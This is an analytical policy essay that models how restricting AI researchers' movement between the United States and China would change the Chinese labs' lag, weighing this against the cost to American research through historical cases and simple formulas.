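The last column of the table can be used to check the people share, s. Without any movers, the average wait for know-how would be K / (1 − s). If K is four months, a people share of 0.8 would mean that Chinese labs needed 20 months to pick up a typical American method from papers, products and their own experiments. The known cases were much faster. Academics came close to AlphaFold 2 in seven months. If that is the typical wait without movers, s is 1 − 4/7, or about 0.43. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months, including training, which suggests an even smaller share.

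These cases probably make rediscovery look too easy, because both developers had outlined how their systems worked. For improvements that leave no trace in a product, the people share, s, could be well above 0.5. Across all methods, a share between 0.1 and 0.4 seems plausible, 0.5 is possible, and 0.8 is hard to reconcile with how quickly Chinese labs have followed.

The fraction of movers a control stops, e, depends on enforcement. Since American law lets most researchers resign and fly home, raising e even to 0.5 would require new powers, and raising it to 0.9 would require something close to an exit ban. The formula also requires counting movers by what they know, so e is zero for a method if the control misses the few people who know it.

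If s is 0.43, stopping half the moves delays the rival by 1.1 months, and stopping 90% delays it by 2.5 months. If s is 0.2, the delays are 0.4 and 0.9 months.

Assuming constant rates simplifies the estimate, but training schedules make the real timing less even. Suppose a lab starts a big training run every three months. A delay of 0.4 months would make an innovation miss its run about one time in seven, and it would then wait three months for the next one. The average delay is still about 0.4 months, but a short delay will usually make no difference to the next model.

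Getting a method late may delay a lab's overall progress by less than the wait itself, because researchers can work on other things in the meantime. Anthropic recently postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled that delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The formula leaves out this adjustment, so its results are more likely to be too high than too low on this count.

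### When a paper is no use without a person

The best argument for mobility controls is that the first-arrival rule may be wrong. None of the laser builders whom Harry Collins interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone. If AI methods work the same way, a lab can't use a method until both the paper and an experienced person have arrived.

Suppose the paper comes out after one month and someone who has used the method arrives after four. Under the first-arrival rule, the lab has what it needs in month one, so a ban on movement changes nothing. If the lab needs both the paper and the person, it has to wait until month four. Under a complete ban, the person never comes, and the lab has to learn the skill through its own experiments. If that takes 12 months from the day the paper appears, the lab can use the method in month 13, nine months later than it could have without the ban.

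A partial control lets some people through, so the lab waits for a recruit while it experiments and uses whichever succeeds first. Let P be the average number of months until an experienced person arrives after the paper, and R the number of months needed to relearn the skill. If arrivals again come at a constant rate, the average wait is

P(1 − e^(−R/P)),

where the e inside the formula is the mathematical constant 2.718. A control that stops half the moves doubles P, and one that stops 90% multiplies it by ten. With P at four months to begin with, the added delays are:

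| Time to relearn by experiment (R) | Half of moves stopped | 90% stopped | All stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 months | 2.5 months | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | 2.4 months | 6.6 months | 8.2 months |
| 24 months | 3.6 months | 14.1 months | 20.0 months |

Here the rival cannot use papers or open weights to get around the control, so the delay is limited only by how long the rival takes to relearn the missing knowledge.

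Scarce compute makes relearning slower. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and the compute for experiments matter equally. The pace of discovery is then proportional to

√(research labour × experiment compute).

A rival lab with as many researchers as an American lab but a tenth of the compute would work at 1/√10, or about 32%, of the American lab's pace. If the American lab could relearn a skill in four months, the rival would need almost 13. Chip controls and mobility controls would therefore strengthen each other, since every cut in the rival's compute would make a missing recruit harder to replace. This also holds under the first-arrival rule, because slower experiments reduce q, which raises both K and s.

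A late recruit doesn't always set a lab back. If a chip shortage keeps a lab from starting its next big training run for six months, the lab loses nothing when a recruit arrives five months late.

The length of the delay depends mainly on how often Chinese labs need a person from America to make an AI method work. For most methods they probably seldom do, because engineers in China can have the necessary experience. An engineer who has rescued one failing run can usually understand a paper about another. Skills also spread between Chinese labs, so the relevant R is that of the fastest lab in the country.

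The argument is more convincing for skills that nobody in China has yet been able to practise, such as keeping a training run stable at ten times the size of any earlier one. A lab can read about such a run, but practising one is expensive. If one in five methods depends on skills like this and has an R of 12 months, a control that stops 90% of moves delays those methods by about six and a half months and may delay the rest by less than one month.

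### Why the delay comes only once

A control that adds three months to the gap adds them once, not every year. Suppose an American lab makes one discovery on the first of each month, and a Chinese lab learns of each discovery four months later. If a control lengthens that delay to five months, the Chinese lab learns of January's discovery in June instead of May, and of February's in July instead of June. It goes one month without learning of a new discovery, then learns of one a month as before.

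Let A(t) be the leader's capability at time t. A follower seven months behind has capability A(t − 7). If a control delays every innovation by 3.3 months, the follower has capability A(t − 10.3) in both 2027 and 2030. Keeping the control for longer preserves the extra delay but doesn't increase it.

Several things could make the gap keep growing:

- Relearning could create a backlog. If the leader produces ten important methods a year and the follower, without recruits, can absorb only eight, the follower's lag grows by about 2.4 months every year.
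- Researchers who are busy relearning other people's methods have less time to discover their own. The follower's whole pace then falls, and a slower pace means a widening gap.
- A lab with a late product may lose customers, and therefore money for chips. Less compute would slow its next model as well.

Losing original research could matter for China, but there is little sign of a backlog of American methods that Chinese labs have yet to adopt. By Epoch AI's measurements, the gap between American and Chinese models has risen and fallen since 2023 without growing steadily, as one would expect if Chinese labs absorb methods about as fast as American labs produce them.

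The extra delay could also shrink over time as a rival trains more of its own people, opens offices abroad and finds ways round the rules, all of which lower s or e. A government would have to keep tightening the control just to hold on to the months it had gained.

### If labs hold back their best models

People may account for a rising share of the know-how that reaches rivals, because what matters is increasingly inside models and methods that outsiders never see. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates, including whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the company. Anthropic has already paused the general release of new frontier models until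 its filters against misuse improve, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

A rival can't distil these models or take hints from them. Labs are also guarding their methods more closely. When the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers," according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

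If this secrecy halves the rate of the other routes, from 0.20 to 0.10 a month, while the rate through people stays at 0.05, the knowledge lag rises from 4 months to 6.7. The share of knowledge that arrives through people rises from a fifth to a third. A control that stops half the moves would then add 1.3 months to the lag, three times as much as it would without the secrecy.

Most of the extra gap in this example comes from the secrecy, which adds 2.7 months even if nobody restricts movement. Secrecy inside a lab also leaves departing employees with less to pass on. If this secrecy also halved the people rate, s would fall back to 0.2, and the control would add 0.9 months.

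Labs publish some information themselves. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve two weeks later, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curves don't reveal training methods, but they could help a rival decide where to look, since they show that OpenAI found large gains in pretraining in 2026.

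### If AI does more of the research

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up a lab's discoveries. METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to three times and reports METR's view that AI doing research is probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates that this would require AI to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12 times.

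Automation could concentrate know-how among fewer people. If AI agents write the code, run the experiments and diagnose the failures, most employees may never learn the details, while the small group that directs the agents may understand why a method works. A control would then have to cover fewer people, but missing one of them would be more damaging. Automation could also turn tacit knowledge into files that a thief could copy, because agents leave a record of what they tried.

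For the rival, AI's more important effect is to speed up rediscovery. Under Cotra's square-root rule, AI that made a Chinese lab's researchers four times as productive would double the pace of its experimental results without any extra chips. In the case where a method needs both a paper and a person, relearning a skill would take six months instead of 12, and a control that stops 90% of moves would delay the rival by 2.5 months instead of 6.6.

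Chinese labs can benefit from using AI in their research without having the world's best model. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 in July at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make experiments run efficiently on chips. But writing kernels is a narrow part of research. American labs have better models for most of the rest, and more chips to run them on.

People would still change employers at their usual rate. If AI doubled the rate of the other routes but left the people rate unchanged, the people share would fall, as the third row shows.

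| Situation | People rate | Rate of other routes | Knowledge lag | People share | Delay if half of moves stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 months | 0.20 | 0.44 months |
| Labs withhold models and methods | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6.7 months | 0.33 | 1.33 months |
| AI speeds up rediscovery | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.2 months | 0.11 | 0.13 months |

If both changes happened, they would cancel out and the delay would return to 0.44 months. The halving and doubling are invented, so the table can't be used to predict which effect will be larger. Withholding takes effect sooner, because a company can do it overnight. Faster rediscovery depends on how good the rival's AI becomes and how many chips it has for experiments, and it won't make papers or product launches come sooner.

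### How much a month is worth

A one-month delay leaves a rival further behind when the leader is moving faster. OpenAI's loss record suggests that the pace of pretraining has changed dramatically. The record tracks log-perplexity, or average loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

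Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old pace but takes about four and a half months at the new one. A control that delayed a rival by 3.3 months would now hold it back by most of that difference, which separates two very different levels of ability.

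There are good reasons to be cautious about the factor of seven. Kaplan points out that loss covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. He also relays a worry that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period and its test sample is small.

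Even if the bend is real, it may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. On that account, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up to where it should have been. Broader measures also show a smaller change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why the loss departs from its trend while two capability indexes do not.

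Google DeepMind's experience is the main evidence against any speed-up from AI. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration in the company's progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, 2026). The company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

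A few weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true. Cotra argues that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so a lab might need growing help from AI just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind.

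A one-month delay would therefore set a rival back by one month of progress at the old pace if Google DeepMind's report is typical, two months if Anthropic is typical, and seven if pretraining loss were all that mattered. Two months seems the most reasonable estimate for the leading labs as a group, because it comes from a broad index and an outside team with access to internal data. But it is based on only one company and one year.

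The usefulness of a delay also depends on how much time a government needs. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. A control that delayed a rival by 0.4 months would offset about a third of that, and one that delayed it by 2.5 months would more than offset it. Lifland thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's present lead. Even the ten-month delay would be much too short for that, and it would happen only if people carry four-fifths of the know-how and a control stops nine in ten moves.

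## What would controls cost the country that imposes them?

Restricting researchers' movement widens the American lead only if it slows Chinese labs more than it slows American ones. Suppose that without restrictions, American labs would reach some level of ability in January 2028 and Chinese labs would reach it seven months later, in August. Restrictions that delay American labs by two months and Chinese labs by one would move those dates to March and September, shrinking the lead to six months.

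The chance of such a result depends on how much American AI research Chinese researchers do and how many of them a control would drive away or keep out.

### How much American AI relies on Chinese researchers

Most estimates are based on NeurIPS authors, grouped by the country of their first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang give the 2019 shares for authors at American institutions. For 2022, Nikkei Asia reports a Chinese share of 38%, and MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) gives a combined Chinese and American share of 75%, which implies an American share of 37%. The Economist counted the 2025 authors.

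| Conference year | Chinese first degree | American first degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 37% |
| 2025 | About 35% | About 35% |

These figures show a small fall in the Chinese share after 2022, whereas the Carnegie Endowment found a rise of four percentage points. The two counts for 2025 used different samples. The Economist chose papers at random, while the Carnegie Endowment used authors with full career histories, which researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission site (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Adding Carnegie's four points to MacroPolo's 38% would give 42%, though the two organisations' figures for 2022 don't quite match. A range of 35% to 42% is reasonable for the Chinese share.

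Because conference data cover frontier labs poorly, The Economist also looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-5. It found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The share is probably higher among researchers, because the list includes marketing, design and leadership staff. The figure also leaves out people born in China who earned all their degrees elsewhere. According to a leaked staff list, half the researchers at Meta's Superintelligence Lab were from China.

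American labs would struggle to find domestic replacements for the researchers they lost. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the American share of the world's top AI researchers at 18% in 2022, against 47% for China. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, more than three times as many as the United States, according to 凤凰网.

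### The case for keeping Chinese researchers out

Supporters of restriction argue that American universities and labs train people who then help a rival. When President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, he said Beijing used some graduate students as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". Representative Riley Moore argued similarly for his bill to end student visas for Chinese citizens. The argument also applies to returnees who steal nothing. The Hoover Institution describes DeepSeek's American-affiliated authors, most of whom are now in China, as "carrying methods and credentials built inside the U.S. research system."

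Supporters of controls can also argue that a few senior returnees matter more than the many researchers who stay. Sheehan and Zhuang, who favour openness, call the ten researchers in their sample who went to China "very high-impact". One was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. A country may do badly if it keeps 87 good researchers but loses one who goes on to found a rival's best lab.

R1, DeepSeek's most famous model, gives little support to the argument about training. The Economist found that none of its core contributors held a degree from outside China. Colleagues with American experience may have helped them, but a ban on Chinese students would not have stopped the core team from getting their degrees.

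The argument about senior returnees is stronger. With 87 researchers staying and ten going to China, each returnee would have to be worth almost nine stayers for the United States to lose on balance. Yang may well be worth more than that. But his effect on China's position depends on how far behind the next-best Chinese lab would have been without him. In July scaling01 forecast that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview within about a week of each other. On that forecast, China would have reached the same level roughly a week later if Moonshot had never existed. The actual delay would have been longer, because Z.ai would have had no Moonshot papers or models to learn from, but it might still have been only weeks.

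### The case for keeping them in the United States

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Nikkei Asia that nobody can know what percentage of Chinese researchers are spies. But he estimates that Chinese researchers contribute a quarter to a third of American AI research, and he finds it "very difficult to imagine" that anything they take could match that. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the New York Times that people see a wider crackdown as a "real threat" to American companies' edge.

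Sheehan's fraction fits the conference figures, but it measures the contribution of all Chinese researchers. The loss from a particular control depends on whom it would exclude and who would replace them. If a university gives the place to an Indian applicant who is almost as good, the United States loses little. Much of the contribution also reaches China. A paper that a Chinese student publishes at Stanford helps readers in Beijing about as much as readers in San Francisco, so it advances AI without adding much to the American lead.

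Sheehan's point is most convincing for researchers at companies, because rivals can't simply read their results. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for American companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms.

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston agree with supporters of restriction that the United States trains people who leave, but they want it to compete harder for them. In Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), they call for new investment in attracting and retaining researchers and in domestic science education. Their 2026 update says the country should treat its advantage as something to be "earned rather than assumed". Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports their conclusion that visa curbs and export controls alone can't close the talent gap, because China now trains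 its own frontier researchers.

Their sample of DeepSeek authors leaves out most of the people who stayed in America, so it supports their claim about China's independence better than their claim that the United States has trouble keeping people. For the same reason, we can conclude little from their finding that longer stays in the United States did not make the DeepSeek authors less likely to return.

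In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) argues more broadly for openness, seeing the contest as one between systems. Simon thinks the American system's advantage has been its ability to attract foreign researchers, keep them and use them well. If so, a control could do damage well beyond the people it covers.

### What the 1920s quotas did to American invention

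In 1921 and 1924 Congress set quotas that sharply cut immigration from eastern and southern Europe. Italian immigration fell by more than 90%, while immigration from Britain and Ireland fell by 19%. Professors and students were exempt, but many of them stopped coming too.

*Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) uses biographies of 82,094 American scientists to estimate how many scientists the United States lost because of its 1924 immigration law. Before 1924, scientists from eastern and southern Europe had arrived in numbers similar to those from the north and west. Afterwards their numbers fell, while arrivals from the north and west kept rising. The estimated loss is 1,164 scientists, or about 38 a year. About 670 of them would have come as students, whom the law did not restrict. Of the eastern and southern European scientists already in the country, 95% stayed.

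Moser and colleagues measured the effect on invention across 646 fields of the physical sciences. They compared American patenting in fields where scientists based in eastern and southern Europe had been prominent before the quotas with American patenting in the other fields. The two groups followed similar trends until 1924. After that, American scientists patented 30% less in the affected fields, relative to the rest, and the decline lasted into the 1950s. Canada, which had no such quotas, saw no decline in the same fields, so a shortage of new ideas in those fields does not explain the American decline.

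The study estimates that the missing scientists themselves would have produced only 1,331 of the 21,674 lost patents, about 6%. Most of the rest would have come from American-born scientists, who may have patented less because they had fewer people to work with. The study gives the example of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, whom the United States kept out from 1954 to 1963. Among his most frequent collaborators, American scientists made up 60% of those who began working with him before the ban and 24% of those who began during it.

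The total seems too high, since it implies 38 lost patents for each missing physical scientist. Comparing fields can exaggerate a national loss. The number of scientists in the affected fields fell by about 18%, and any who moved to other fields and patented there would have widened the measured difference without any loss to the country. But such moves can't explain the whole difference, because American-born scientists who had worked in the affected fields before the quotas also became less productive than their counterparts in other fields.

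Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) looked at which inventors and counties lost the most immigrants and found smaller effects. Patenting fell by 11% among the affected inventors and by 15% in the affected counties. This seems to be partly because factories had fewer workers and so less scope for specialised jobs and machinery, a mechanism that has little to do with AI research.

Evidence from mathematics suggests the losses could be smaller. In 2012 the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran examined what happened after Soviet mathematicians began moving to the United States in larger numbers after 1991. American mathematicians in the same fields published less, apparently because the newcomers competed with them for a limited number of posts. A university with a fixed number of places might therefore lose less from a visa ban than the quota studies suggest. AI labs are growing quickly, so their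 researchers compete less for jobs, although they do compete for chips.

### When visas are scarce, companies hire abroad

The yearly limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign subsidiaries. She first compared firms that depended heavily on H-1B workers with firms that depended on them less, before and after the cut. She then compared firms that won the visa lottery with firms that lost, which should otherwise be similar because chance decides which applications go ahead.

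*How Restricting Skilled Immigration Could Spur Offshoring* (Glennon, 2019) found, using two methods, that firms short of visas hired more people abroad. The multinationals most able to move work abroad hired 0.9 people at their foreign subsidiaries for every visa the government refused. The biggest increases were in Canada, India and China, and the subsidiaries also patented more.

Large AI companies can hire researchers at offices abroad, which makes a visa ban less harmful to them but also less useful. A lab that hires a Chinese researcher in Vancouver instead of San Francisco loses some convenience but keeps the researcher's work. The researcher also learns the same secrets and can leave for Beijing just as easily. A ban hurts universities and start-ups more, because few of them can open an office abroad.

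Frontier labs are unlikely to follow the earlier multinationals into China. Anthropic doesn't even let customers there use its models. But a visa ban could still send work to China if the researchers it keeps out join Chinese companies. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too."

### Qian Xuesen

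Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, advised the military during the Second World War and applied for American citizenship in 1949. A year later the government took away his security clearance because it suspected he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

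When Qian then tried to go to China, officials detained him. For the next five years the government had an order to deport him but would not let him leave, partly so that his military knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in September 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, under secretary of the navy when the case began, called forcing Qian out "the stupidest thing this country ever did." By the end of 1956 Qian was running China's new missile research academy. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970.

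The five-year wait probably made Qian's knowledge of particular American weapons less useful. But he could still train engineers, organise a laboratory and choose which problems to work on, and China had hardly anyone else who could do those things for rockets.

Nobody knows how many years Qian saved China. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, designs and advisers until 1960, and the first ballistic missile China built was a copy of a Soviet one. Qian's case is famous because he turned out to be important, while few people remember the scientists who went home in the same years and had less effect. A single AI researcher would matter less to China today, since its labs already employ thousands of capable people.

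Still, the case shows how suspicion can lead a researcher who meant to stay to return home. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Many of the criminal cases against Chinese researchers in those years collapsed. In 2025 a researcher named Yao Shunyu (not the one who joined Tencent) left Anthropic for Google, partly over what he called Anthropic's "anti-China statements", according to The Star. He stayed in the United States, but another researcher in his position might leave the country.

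### When the cost overtakes the gain

A control delays the rival once, but a smaller research workforce slows American labs every year. Cotra's square-root rule, under which labour and compute matter equally, gives a rough idea of how quickly the cost adds up. If a control removes a fraction x of American research labour and leaves compute unchanged, the work that would have taken 12 months takes

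12 / √(1 − x) months.

The table shows how long it would take for the loss to cancel a one-month delay to the rival.

| Research labour lost | Delay to American labs per year of progress | Time until a one-month gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 months | About 17 years |
| 4% | 0.25 months | 4 years |
| 10% | 0.65 months | About 18 months |
| 19% | 1.33 months | 9 months |

In the last row, Chinese researchers make up 38% of the workforce and half of them leave. American labs would finish 18 months' worth of progress two months late. If the control delayed China by one month, the result would be the same as in the January 2028 example.

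A loss that large would take something like a mass expulsion. Flynn and colleagues measured more realistic falls after 2016, of 15% in Chinese students' enrolment in American doctorates and 4% in graduates staying for a first job. Together these would eventually reduce the number of Chinese researchers by about 18%, which would shrink the whole workforce by 7% if nobody replaced them. American labs would then lose about 0.44 months of progress a year, enough to cancel a one-month gain in a little over two years. But the workforce would take a decade or more to shrink that far, and other recruits would fill some of the gaps.

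Chinese labs learn from American ones, so a delay at American labs would also slow China somewhat, and the American lead would shrink by less than the full delay. But some of the researchers the United States lost would go to work in China. If 1,000 of the roughly 3,600 Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors in the United States joined the 10,000 in China, China's research workforce on this measure would grow by about a tenth, and by the same rule its pace would rise by about 5%.

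Judging by these calculations, a broad control looks like a poor choice for a government that wants to stay ahead for many years. If it needs to stay ahead for only a few months, for example to repair vulnerable software, the loss of labour may hardly matter in that time. Stopping people from leaving would then work better than refusing students, which would do almost nothing to China's labs in those months. An exit ban might still scare off future recruits, but that loss would come later.

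### Keeping people, recruiting them and guarding secrets

The United States could reduce departures by making it easier to stay. Sheehan wants the government to let Chinese citizens with doctorates work in the country more easily. Many of them now wait years for a green card, partly because the law limits how many people from any one country can get one. If secure residence halved the number who leave for China, it would delay Chinese labs by about 0.4 to 1.1 months, the same as a control that stops half the moves. It would also add to American research instead of reducing it.

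It's unclear whether that many people would stay for a green card. Some of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees left to found companies or become professors, and a visa alone would not have matched those opportunities. A more welcoming policy would also attract more researchers, and some of them would leave. But if the number of researchers in the country rose by 20% while their chance of leaving halved, departures would still fall by 40%.

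Residence rights can't fix everything that makes people want to leave. RIETI's *China in Transition* reports that in a March 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, about 75% said they were considering leaving the country because conditions for research were getting worse. Unhappy researchers were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower.

Recruiting the rival's best researchers takes labour from one country and gives it to the other. It could also reach people like R1's core team, who have no American degree and whom American controls on leaving could not affect. Kaiming He is an example of what the United States can gain. He was working at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing when he and his colleagues invented ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks. According to 凤凰网, *Nature* ranks their paper as the most cited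 of this century. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind.

China's travel approvals make it much harder for American labs to recruit researchers who are already well known. The labs would have to find them earlier, as students, but Proclamation 10043 keeps some of those students out of the United States. Damien Ma of Carnegie China has called for the US government to withdraw the proclamation for this reason, arguing that rapid American progress depends heavily on talent from China.

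Labs can also keep a few important secrets from everyone who doesn't need them, whatever their nationality. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology, according to The Star. No visa rule would have prevented that, but keeping sensitive details out of widely shared channels might have limited the damage.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them Chinese citizens, and wants to protect one training method. A nationality rule would bar all 300 from the method, including those who need it for their work, and leave the other 700 free to take it elsewhere. If only 40 people need to know the method, the lab could limit it to them. Up to 960 people would then lose access, but none of them would need the method to do their jobs. The lab might miss mistakes or other uses for the method that researchers outside the group would have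 found. One of the 40 could also leave and take the method with them, so the lab would have a strong reason to pay them well and help them settle.
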